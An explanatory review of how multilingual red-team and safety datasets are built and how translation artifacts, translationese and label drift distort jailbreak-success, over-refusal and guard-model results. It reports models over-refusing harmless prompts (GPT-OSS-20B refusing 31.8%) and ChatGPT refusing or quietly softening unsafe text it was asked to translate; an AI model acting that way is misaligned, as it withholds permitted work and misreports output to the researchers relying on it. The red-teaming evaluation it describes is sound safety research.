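# Translated and synthetic red-team data: how artifacts arise and what they do to AI safety in non-dominant languages

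## How safety data is made for languages other than English

Red-team data consists of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a language model, sometimes paired with model responses. Developers use it to test how a model responds to dangerous requests and to train the model, or a separate filter, to handle them better. Most of it is in English. For other languages, research teams usually translate English prompts or have a language model write and reword new ones. Prompts written from scratch by speakers of the language are much rarer.

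A non-dominant language is one that safety work serves poorly compared with English, however many speakers it has. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train models. Bengali falls below that threshold, although it has about 230 million native speakers according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026).

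### What red-team data is for

In a safety test, researchers send harmful prompts to a model, score the answers and compute the attack success rate, which is the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer. Studies differ over what counts as harmful. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for ten country-language pairs, counts even partial or indirect guidance as a successful attack and tallies irrelevant or incoherent replies separately. Some other studies count any answer that is not a refusal as a success. Readers can therefore seldom compare rates from different papers without checking the scoring rules.

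A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models in up to 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, while Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT gave harmful answers to 4.2% and refused 3.2%. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, so most would miss this difference. Harmless test prompts are produced in other languages in much the same way as harmful ones. For example, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the downsides of safety training across languages, uses translated over-refusal benchmarks for Chinese,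 Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

Developers can also use the same kind of data to train a model to refuse, by pairing harmful prompts with suitable answers and adjusting the model until it gives such answers itself. This can work with little data. After Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 500 pairs in ten languages, 30% of which contained unsafe requests, its average share of unsafe answers in nine languages other than English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%.

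Developers also use safety data to train guard models, which are classifiers that mark prompts or responses as safe or harmful and work alongside the model that talks to the user. Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, screens both prompts and responses. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, it supports eight languages, not including Polish. Training a guard model requires many labeled examples of harmful and harmless text, and few languages have a ready supply.

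### Native prompts

A native prompt is one that a speaker first wrote in the target language. It comes closest to what real users type, because its wording comes directly from the writer's own habits of speech.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya red-teaming set, described in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, by paying native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts around a list of harm categories. They collected 7,419 prompts, roughly 900 per language. The team asked writers to vary their wording and barred them from using outside texts. Writers also translated their prompts into English without Google Translate and labelled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it takes cultural or historical knowledge. About a third of the prompts were labelled local, but the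 share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Some of that spread may reflect differences between writers rather than languages, since the team warned in its guidelines that many submissions had got this label wrong.

Native speakers have written other collections too. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains prompts by Kazakh writers and emphasises how young people phrase things. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, with 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand. Samples written by native speakers can still be unbalanced, and about two-thirds of AraSafe's contributors came from Egypt. Such collections are also hard to organise. AfriHate, a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

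### Local adaptation

Most of the remaining routes start with a seed prompt, the original from which translations or variants are made. Direct translation changes the language but keeps the scenario, names and institutions. Local adaptation, which many papers call transcreation or cultural adaptation, rewrites the seed around the people, laws and institutions of the target society. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud that exploits *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant gives the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Translating a generic English prompt about scams would not produce this scenario.

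The cost of an adaptation depends on how much of the work people do. Professional transcreators for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, were paid between $19 and $54 an hour, Mustafa and Wu report. CultureGuard used a language model to adapt its data and machine translation to translate it, producing 386,000 samples in nine languages. Its changes include replacing the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number. Mustafa and Wu object that such substitutions still rely on a Western list of harms. That seems right for this example, because the new prompt is about an Indian document, but somebody thought of the harm with an American one in mind. LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, combined machine translation with rewriting by a model and correction by people, which reduced its translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

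### Translation by people and by machines

MultiJail is a small, carefully translated dataset. Deng and colleagues took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-team collection by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. A separate group of native speakers then checked a random subset against a target pass rate of 97%. The dataset contains 3,150 prompts, the same 315 in ten languages including English. Because the prompts were translated directly, without cultural adaptation, American scenarios in the English originals remain American in the other languages.

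Machine translation costs far less than professional translation. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong court judgments, uses the American Translators Association's recommended minimum of $0.12 a word, at which one judgment of 11,585 words costs $1,390. GPT-4o translates it for about $0.39, and adding a human editor at $0.04 a word raises the cost to about a third of the professional price. At these rates, translating 1,000 red-team prompts of 20 words each would cost $2,400 per language with a professional and less than a dollar with GPT-4o. This estimate is based on legal text, and rates for a rare language may well be higher.

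Besides the cost, translators can be hard to find. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a large machine translation project at Meta, describes a shortage of professional translators for low-resource languages and adds that translators may not want to work on toxic text. The project's translators were told what the material contained and could decline it, partly because people in some countries may not be free to work on such text.

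XSafety combines machine translation with human proofreading. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,800 prompts, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The original prompts were Chinese for 13 of the issues and came from an English dataset for the other. The team used Google Translate to produce versions in the rest of XSafety's ten languages, and professional translators proofread the output twice. They changed 15.5% of it in the first round and 3.4% in the second, for a total of $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt. The team also asked them to adjust any sentence that did not express a harm in the target culture, so XSafety includes a little local adaptation. But before translation, the team had manually removed prompts that referred specifically to China, which made the set easier to use across languages but took out its most local material.

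Many larger datasets skip full proofreading. *PolyGuard* (2025), which provides guard models and their data for 17 languages, used two automatic translation systems, TowerInstruct and NLLB. According to Mustafa and Wu, 77% of its 1.91 million training samples are machine translations of English material. Some evidence suggests that machine translation is good enough for a rough safety measurement. When Deng and colleagues replaced MultiJail's human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average share of unsafe answers rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. However, an average over nine languages can hide differences between them, and similar averages do not mean that the same prompts drew the unsafe answers.

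### Language models as translators and authors

General-purpose language models can also translate, with some advantages over older systems. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a Hindi project that used Llama-3.1-405B because it kept code, formulas and web links intact, while standard machine translation corrupted them. After quality filtering, 40,000 of the project's samples trained a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

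Translating red-team data is harder when the translator is a model with safety training. According to Mustafa and Wu, SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu's translation service because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes modified the unsafe answers it did translate. A refusal leaves a visible gap, but a softened translation looks like any other row in the file, and the team may not find it without a bilingual reader.

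Text that a model writes or paraphrases is the furthest from real users. Aakanksha and colleagues used this method to turn even the Aya set into training data, because its 7,419 prompts were too few for the usual training methods. They had Command R+, a model from their own company, Cohere, rephrase 100 native prompts per language and produce alternatives. Two models answered the new prompts, and GPT-4 acted as a model judge (a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human) to pick the better answer. The finished safety set had 5,457 examples, and although people had written the seed prompts, models had written or chosen nearly everything in it.

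Neuwinger and colleagues made 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English seeds, about 720 prompts per seed. Their method turns each seed into a template with open slots, adds two paraphrases of the template in each language, and has a model fill the slots several times, sometimes with local names and organisations. Although the fillings vary, the scenarios still come from the 2,500 English prompts, so a million prompts made this way contain much less independent information than a million prompts from different people.

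Speakers of the language can make the final selection from prompts written by a model. For XL-SafetyBench, a model with web search proposed harms specific to each country, and a model then wrote 16 candidate prompts per topic. A model judge kept four, and two native speakers chose the final three. This gives prompts local content and a human check, but it requires two annotators per country, and the wording still comes from a model.

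### How common translated data is

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general abilities. Eight were entirely native, two entirely translated, two entirely synthetic, and 25 mixed these sources. They conclude that translation from English is the dominant method across the collection, since a mixed benchmark may be almost all translation. A dataset's makeup can also be hard to determine. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks for how native their data was, agreement with the original scores was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

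The seeds are English because most LLM safety research is about English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the subject. Papers that dealt only with English outnumbered those that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth of the attention that English did. The survey counted the languages that papers study, not the origin of their data, so it does not measure the share of prompts that are translated. It does show that most of the raw material and harm categories come from English-language research.

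Translation and generation dominate mostly because of cost, but there is also a scientific reason. If the prompts are the same in every language, differences in the results should not come from differences in the requests. Aakanksha and colleagues already had a set of natively written prompts, but they translated its English prompts into their other test languages to make a second benchmark, because their writers might have described harms of differing severity. Parallel sets stay in use for years. For example, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) still compared training methods on MultiJail in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Teams that translate can also copy the English labels instead of labelling the prompts again. This is safe only if there is no label drift, which occurs when translation or rewriting changes a prompt's true label but the recorded label stays the same.

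### Artifacts and shortcuts

Each of these methods leaves artifacts in the text. An artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was made rather than from what it is meant to measure. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from an artifact and that works on similar data but fails elsewhere.

Suppose a team trains a guard model on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. Of the harmful ones, 450 open with a command; of the benign ones, only 50 do, perhaps because they came from a collection of questions. Now take a rule that reads nothing but the opening and calls every command harmful. It is right about 450 harmful prompts and about the 450 benign ones that open in some other way, so its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. In general, with classes of equal size,

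accuracy = ½ × (*h* + 1 − *b*),

where *h* is the share of harmful prompts that open with a command and *b* the share of benign ones. Here *h* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. Among users who give commands equally often for good and bad purposes, *h* equals *b*, the two cancel, and accuracy drops to 50%, which is what a coin would achieve. A test set from the same production line would not reveal the problem, because the rule scores 90% there too.

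Translation can supply the same kind of clue. If a team translates its harmful prompts but takes its benign ones from native text, then translationese, the regular differences between translated text and text first written in the same language, can separate the classes as well as the commands do in the example. One defence is to build matched pairs, two prompts alike in all but one respect. Neuwinger and colleagues fill the same template once with harmful and once with harmless content, so a classifier can learn very little from the opening words. However, when safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample, they endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because the toned-down version still read as a harmful request. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal on this data, including some of those in GPT-OSS-20B's 31.8%, may therefore have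 been reasonable.

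## Translationese: the traces translation leaves in text

The linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term translationese in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Most of the features it covers are not mistakes, and *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) notes that translationese is not generally a sign of poor quality. A proofreader can therefore correct every error in a set of translated prompts and still leave most of the translationese in place.

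### Four kinds of trace

The translation scholar Mona Baker argued that certain features appear in translations whatever the source language. In each example below, the first sentence is the source and the second is an English rendering of its translation.

Simplification makes the wording plainer and less varied, so "She trudged home through the slush" becomes "She walked home through the snow". Explicitation spells out what the source only implied, so "It was raining. We stayed in" becomes "It was raining, and therefore we stayed at home". Normalisation replaces unusual or casual wording with standard wording, so "Trains are a joke today, gonna be late" becomes "The trains are unreliable today, and I will be late".

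Gideon Toury, another translation scholar, emphasised interference, the marks that a particular source language leaves in a translation. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German phrase that a language model translated as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". Interference can occur alongside normalisation, which moves a text towards the conventions of the target language, so the same translation can be blander than native writing in its vocabulary and more foreign in its phrasing.

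### Measuring translationese

A common measure of simplification is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Take this passage:

"The old house was big. The garden was huge, and the kitchen was enormous."

The passage has 14 tokens. "The" and "was" each occur three times, which leaves 10 types, so the ratio of types to tokens is 10/14, or 0.71. If a translator uses one word for "big", "huge" and "enormous", the passage still has 14 tokens but only 8 types, and the ratio falls to 8/14, or 0.57. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Writing the first passage out twice gives 10/28, or 0.36, with no change in vocabulary, so ratios are comparable only between texts of similar length.

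Function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore", are much more revealing. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, took speeches from the European Parliament, half of them originally English and half translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. They cut the text into 2,000 chunks of about 2,000 words and counted 300 function words in each. They gave a classifier only these counts, so that it couldn't rely on differences in topic. It separated translated from original chunks with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. "Therefore" made up 0.287% of the words in translations and 0.153% in original speeches, which fits explicitation. "He" was less than half as common in translations as in original speeches.

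Volansky, Ordan and Wintner later tested many features one at a time on English text. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, list the accuracies:

| Feature | Accuracy in telling translated from original text |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | 72% |
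| Pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Function words | 96% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Three-word sequences with at least two function words | 100% |

The best features are ones that few readers would notice.

Translationese also varies with the source language. Koppel and Ordan's method identified which of the five languages a chunk was translated from 92.7% of the time. When they trained a classifier on translations from one Romance language and tested it on another, it separated translated from original English with 84.5% to 91.5% accuracy. When either language was Finnish, accuracy was mostly between 56% and 62%. One reason is that "me" is rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English but more common in translations from German. Safety datasets translated from English seeds should therefore share some traces within each target language. XSafety,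 whose seeds are mostly Chinese, may have different ones.

These accuracies do not carry over to single prompts. At the rates above, a 2,000-word chunk contains "therefore" about six times if it is translated and three times if it is original. In 20-word prompts, the word would appear in roughly one translated prompt in 17 and one original prompt in 33, so it would not help classify most prompts. A classifier can combine many such weak clues, but a short prompt contains far fewer of them. Detectors also lose accuracy on kinds of text they were not trained on, as Rabinovich and Wintner (2016) confirmed in *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, and parliamentary speeches are very different from chat messages.

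### What machine translation adds

Suppose human translators render a word one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. If a system always picks the most likely option, the second will disappear. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) looked for this loss in three kinds of translation system, one statistical and two based on neural networks, in *Machine Translationese*. They trained each system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs, had it translate the same sentences again, and compared the output with its training text. This should be the easiest possible test, since the right answers were in the training data.

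All three systems lost variety in both French and Spanish. In French, the 1,000 most common words made up 79.8% of the training text and 82.0% of the output of the best system, a transformer (the design that today's language models use). The type-token ratio fell by almost a third, from 3.02 to 2.07 distinct words per 1,000 words. But a measure that tracks variety from passage to passage fell only from 119.4 to 115.7. This suggests that an ordinary paragraph of the transformer's output would not look especially repetitive, and that the transformer mainly dropped rare words and forms. For example, the feminine form *présidente* occurred 1,490 times in the training text and 617 times in the transformer's version.

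Human correction leaves some of these traces in place. Antonio Toral, whose work Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite, found that corrected machine translations were simpler, more standard and closer to the source than translations people made from scratch. XSafety's proofread prompts are also corrected machine translations.

According to research reviewed in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, general-purpose language models vary their wording more than specialised translation systems do, but their translations remain easy to distinguish from human writing. Li and colleagues asked three professional translators to mark unnatural passages in 2,700 translations by models including GPT-4, and classed a translation as affected if the translators marked more than 20% of it. On average, 45% of the English-to-Chinese translations and 51% of the German-to-English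 ones were affected. This definition of translationese is narrower than the statistical one because it counts only what an expert finds awkward.

Asking for a natural style did not reliably help, and in one case the share for GPT-4 rose from 50% to 53%. When GPT-4 instead polished a translation it had already made, the share fell from 43% to 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the models can write more naturally but have learned from their training examples to translate literally. In a sample of those examples, the experts found the same problem in 40% of the English-to-Chinese translations and 34% of the German-to-English ones. The experts ranked translations as more natural when models were trained on polished examples. A model that polishes a red-team prompt may also soften it, a risk these experiments did not test.

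### Text that models write directly in another language

Having a model write new prompts directly in the target language does not entirely avoid translationese. Valentini and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human writing from human translations, then applied them to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 had written directly in each language. The German classifier, which was 99.8% accurate on human text, labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. The shares in Spanish were 56.6% and 34.7%.

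Part of this could reflect how models write in any language, so the team ran the same test in English. The English classifier also flagged some model text, but a classifier trained on a more carefully filtered set of speeches flagged little or none. On the filtered data, the models' German still scored 18 to 26 points higher than their English, which is hard to explain by model style alone.

A native speaker who judged single sentences marked none of Gemini's German as translated. The sample had only 60 sentences, few of them Gemini's, and the classifier had much longer passages. But the difference between their results also fits the models' word choices, because readers tend to notice an odd word but miss a change in how often an ordinary one appears. Both models mostly avoided rare words typical of translations, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), while their use of common words such as *auch*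 ("also") was closer to translated German than to native German.

It is unclear why models produce translationese. They may do some of their processing in a form close to English, or they may imitate translations in their training data. Valentini and colleagues found less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, and suggest that models may see fewer translations in those languages. That explanation is doubtful for Pashto, because a large share of web text in low-resource languages is machine-translated, as *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes. The classifier used to detect translationese was also less accurate for Pashto, at 87.5%, and some of the Wikipedia articles it was trained on as examples of native text may have been translations.

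### The 2020 study of translation artifacts

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that traces of translation can change how accurate a model appears to be. Its main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Professional translators had translated XNLI, the standard multilingual test for this task, from English into 14 other languages, working on the two sentences of each pair separately.

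The team trained models on the original English dataset, on English paraphrases made by machine-translating it into Finnish or Spanish and back, and on the Finnish and Spanish translations themselves. The paraphrases contained traces of translation. Every version had the same number of examples, so none had the advantage of extra data.

On XNLI, models trained on translated text did better. The largest gain, 4.6 points, came when the team also machine-translated the test into English. But XNLI is itself a translation everywhere except in English, so the team needed a test that was not. They had native Spanish speakers write 2,490 new examples, then had these translated into English. The results for XLM-R, a multilingual model, were:

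| Test set | Trained on original English | Trained on English translated into Finnish and back |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, average of 15 languages | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| XNLI, machine-translated into English | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| XNLI, original English | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| New Spanish test, original | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| New Spanish test, human translation into English | 77.5% | 78.8% |

The gains appear only when the test is a translation. Matching the type of text, original or translated, could matter more than matching the language. On the machine-translated English test, XLM-R scored 80.5% after training on machine-translated Finnish and 77.9% after training on original English.

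In English inference data, pairs in which the first sentence implies the second often share many words, and models learn to rely on that overlap. Translating the sentences separately reduces it. If both English sentences contain "kid" and "car", a Spanish translator may write *niño* and *coche* in one sentence, then *chico* and *auto* in the other. Consistent with this, models trained on original English chose "implies" too rarely outside English. XLM-R gave that answer for 27.0% of pairs, when the true share was 33.3%. Training on back-translated text raised the figure to 33.1%. On a separate English test with misleading word overlap, the same change in training raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, an English model, from 64.9% to 80.6%. However, it also made the model worse at recognising opposites, with accuracy falling from 72.9% to 56.6%.

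In question answering, the effect was much smaller, usually under one point, because the translators had seen each question together with the passage that answered it, which kept their wording consistent. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that models lose less accuracy outside English than XNLI results had suggested. They also acknowledged that the artifact might already be in the original English data, and that translation might only disrupt it.

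The overlap mechanism requires two texts, so it cannot affect a guard model that reads only a prompt. It could affect a model that reads both a prompt and its response if a team translated the two separately. This is an inference from the 2020 result, which did not involve safety data.

### What later studies found

Translation still changes scores on current models. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of answers, using the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. Scores were higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On XNLI, average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 81.2% on human translations and 87.1%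 on the language model's translations, so changing the translator removed more than half of the apparent gap between English and the other languages.

Du and colleagues think the model's translations are easier for other models because they stay closer to the English source. Errors in the human translations could also explain the difference in scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) links translation errors to drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. Du and colleagues' comparison does not separate the two explanations, so it does not establish which score is more trustworthy. The higher score is fairer if the human translations contain errors, but the lower one is fairer if the model's translations resemble English more than real users' writing does.

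A translated test can still rank models correctly. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated exam questions and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.89, where the native test covered similar school subjects, to 0.51, where it covered facts about Sweden. Missing local content probably explains the low figure more than style does, though the Swedish test also used a different answer format. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), an audit of Chinese benchmarks, argues that no single estimate captures the whole effect of translation.

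### From exam questions to typed requests

Most of this evidence comes from speeches, news articles and test questions. Requests that people type into a chatbot are shorter and more casual, which gives a translator more to normalise. A German translator given "hey can u check my cv b4 monday, its a mess lol" must first choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, because English "you" does not distinguish them. The abbreviations and the missing apostrophe have no direct equivalents, so the translation will probably be a complete sentence with standard spelling. The translator may also replace the idiom "its a mess" with a plain adjective and leave out "lol".

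Translation also tends to miss habits of real users that have no source in the English prompt. Many Hindi speakers mix English words into their messages and type in Latin letters, but a translator asked for Hindi will normally use only Hindi words, written in Devanagari. Direct translation also keeps the names and places in the English prompt, so a prompt about John from Ohio would stand out in a collection of requests from Indian users. These are predictions from what scholars know about normalisation and interference, and they don't establish how large the effects are in red-team data.

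Some dataset instructions call for a change of register. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, told translators to use a formal or neutral register unless the context demanded otherwise. It also told them to preserve tone and keep a mixture of commands, rhetorical questions and incomplete phrases, so it guarded against some kinds of normalisation while asking for another. *CREST* (2025), a project to build safety classifiers for many languages, warned its translating model against cleaning up a prompt so much that it seemed less harmful. The warning shows that the team expected this problem, but not how often it occurred.

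### Measurements on safety prompts

Du and colleagues also tested safety prompts from PolyGuard. In the eight languages for which they used PolyGuard's own translations, accuracy was 4.4 to 7.5 points lower than in English. They had a language model translate the prompts into five more languages, and the loss was only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four of these but 6.8 in the fifth, Tamil. This comparison is weaker evidence than the XNLI result because the two groups contain different languages, but it is consistent with that result. A team that tests a guard model only on prompts translated by a language model may therefore underestimate how much worse the guard model performs for people who write in their own words.

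Even careful human translation leaves problems. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers rated 945 pairs of prompts from MultiJail, a set whose creators had aimed for a 97% pass rate. They judged 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. The study also examined 12 prompts that had perfect translation scores but unusually large differences in safety between languages. In five of them, a native speaker found the translation less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. Because these prompts were chosen for their extreme results, they don't show how common such shifts are, only that they can occur in translations with top quality scores.

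Other checks were more favourable. *Who Pays More for Safety?* had native speakers rate samples of 50 prompts translated by GPT-4o. None received the lowest score for naturalness or fidelity, and 41 of 50 received the highest score for fidelity. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 97% agreement when human reviewers checked 100 prompts translated by Google Translate. These results are good evidence that the translations kept their meaning, but weaker evidence about style, because an accurate translation can still be worded in a way nobody would type.

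Some research has directly tested whether mixed-language prompts read naturally. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), raters excluded 21 items that they could not make sense of as sentences. In 19 of these, the two parts that the researchers varied were in the same language, so mixing languages was evidently not the reason they were unreadable. But the researchers assembled the mixtures to a fixed design, while people who switch languages in daily life do so where it feels natural to them.

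None of these ratings measures how far translated red-team prompts differ from native ones in function words, lexical variety or spelling. The Aya set would allow a first comparison, since it has both native prompts and translations of its English prompts. The writers chose their own scenarios, so a fair test would have to match prompts by topic and length before comparing these features.

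## When translation changes whether a prompt is harmful

If a translated prompt sounds foreign but still asks for the same thing as the English prompt, the English label still applies. Label drift occurs when translation changes the request itself. A harmful prompt may become harmless, or a harmless one offensive, but still carry its original label.

### Slurs and coded terms

Hateful messages often depend on a single word, and mistranslating that word can remove the hate while leaving a fluent sentence. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) studied this with online messages in Italian, Chinese and a mixture of English and Tamil that people had already labelled for hatred of LGBTQIA+ people. The team had GPT-3.5 classify each message, translate it into English, and then classify the translation.

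After translation into English, the share of hateful messages that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 89% to 68% for Italian, from 74% to 66% for Chinese and from 50% to 29% for English-Tamil. Native speakers who reviewed some of the mistakes found that GPT-3.5 had translated a southern Italian slur for gay men as "a rich man", because the slur resembles the Italian word for "rich". It had also turned a number that Tamil speakers use as a coded insult for transgender people into a score out of ten, which read as a compliment. Other mistakes made messages seem hateful when they weren't. For example, GPT-3.5 classified the literal English translation of a common Italian curse that invokes a saint as hatred of gay people, although the curse has nothing to do with sexuality.

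Further training on each dataset improved the results, but they remained worse for the translations. On the Italian messages, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed hate and false alarms, reached 0.84 for the originals and 0.74 for the translations. This suggests that the translations had lost information that a better classifier could not recover.

However, translation usually preserves enough toxicity to be useful for detection. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared two ways of finding toxic text in languages other than English. One translated the text into English and used an English classifier. The other used a classifier that supported the original language but was trained on a different kind of text. The best translation pipeline did better in 13 of 16 languages. Its advantage was smaller in languages with less digital text, where translation is also worse.

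These experiments all used translation into English. Red-team data is mostly translated from English, so the translator has to find equivalents for English slurs, which the target language may not have.

### Softened, intensified and garbled requests

Softening is harder to notice than a mistranslated slur, because each word may have a defensible translation. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They gave the model example translations that annotators had chosen for keeping the original tone. People rated 200 translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone, and the average was 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil. Annotators said that the Tamil versions often toned down insults or used polite substitutes,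 even when the meaning was right.

Only two people rated the Tamil translations. They gave an average of only 3.30 to the reference translations that other annotators had chosen, so part of the gap may come from strict raters. Human translators can also soften text. The volunteers who helped choose the examples came from public-sector organisations, and Ge and colleagues report that these volunteers applied stricter moral standards to the translations they wrote.

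Translation can also make a harmless prompt harmful. The question "Where can I shoot my sister on her wedding day?" is about photography, but many languages use different verbs for taking a picture and firing a gun. If the translator picks the wrong verb, the question becomes a threat. With the right verb, the label stays correct but the ambiguity disappears, so the prompt no longer tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. A test made of such prompts therefore becomes easier even when the translation is correct.

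In other cases the translation stops making sense. One of the English-Tamil messages in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* threatened to hit someone with a slipper. GPT-3.5 read the word for "with a slipper" as a person's name and translated the message as a remark about needing to talk to that person. If a red-team prompt is mistranslated like this, a harmless reply shows only that the model did not receive the harmful request.

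### Toxicity that the translator adds

Researchers have measured added toxicity, meaning toxic content in a translation that was not in the source, on a much larger scale than softening. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) provided lists of toxic words in 200 languages. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues used these lists in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) to check translations of 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", were built from templates, and none contained a listed word in English.

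The share of translations with a toxic word ranged from 0% to 5% depending on the language, and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum was 5% partly because the team dropped languages with higher rates, which it attributed to faulty word lists. Sentences about sexual orientation gained a toxic word in 1.5% of translations, compared with 0.4% for sentences about disability and other aspects of ability.

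Some of these errors were ordinary mistranslations, such as translating "gangly" into Catalan as a strong insult. In others, the system added a toxic word that corresponded to nothing in the source. Translation quality and added toxicity were almost uncorrelated across languages (-0.06), so a good overall quality score does not mean that a system adds little toxicity.

The word lists were accurate in some languages and poor in others. Native speakers confirmed all but 313 of the 5,264 flagged Kinyarwanda translations, but found that 29 of the 49 flagged in Simplified Chinese were not toxic in context. Costa-jussà and colleagues also left out toxicity deleted in translation, which matters more for red-team data. Their source sentences contained no listed words, so the translator had nothing to soften.

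Translation systems have since improved. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used a classifier instead of word lists to compare the toxicity of source texts and their translations across 207 languages. It concluded that its own systems and two older ones reliably preserved the source's level of toxicity. But the test flags a translation only when toxicity rises, so it would miss one that softened a harmful prompt. Added toxicity is mainly a risk for the harmless prompts in a safety dataset, since a harmful prompt that gains an insult is still harmful.

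### Translators that refuse

A language model with safety training may refuse to translate a harmful prompt, as ChatGPT did while SafetyBench was being built. Refusal rates vary greatly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports that GPT-4o declined to translate only one of 300 harmful requests into Chinese. The Meta team found that Llama 3.1 8B refused often enough to threaten its coverage of toxic text. After the model was trained further on translation examples, annotators found no refusals in the samples they checked in five languages. But the retraining sometimes made toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages, so a model that never refuses may still translate toxic text badly.

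If the translator refuses the most serious prompts and the team drops them, the test in the target language will contain fewer serious prompts than the English one, even if every remaining label is correct. Some teams instead send unsafe text to a different translator, which keeps those prompts in the test but can give harmful and harmless prompts different styles.

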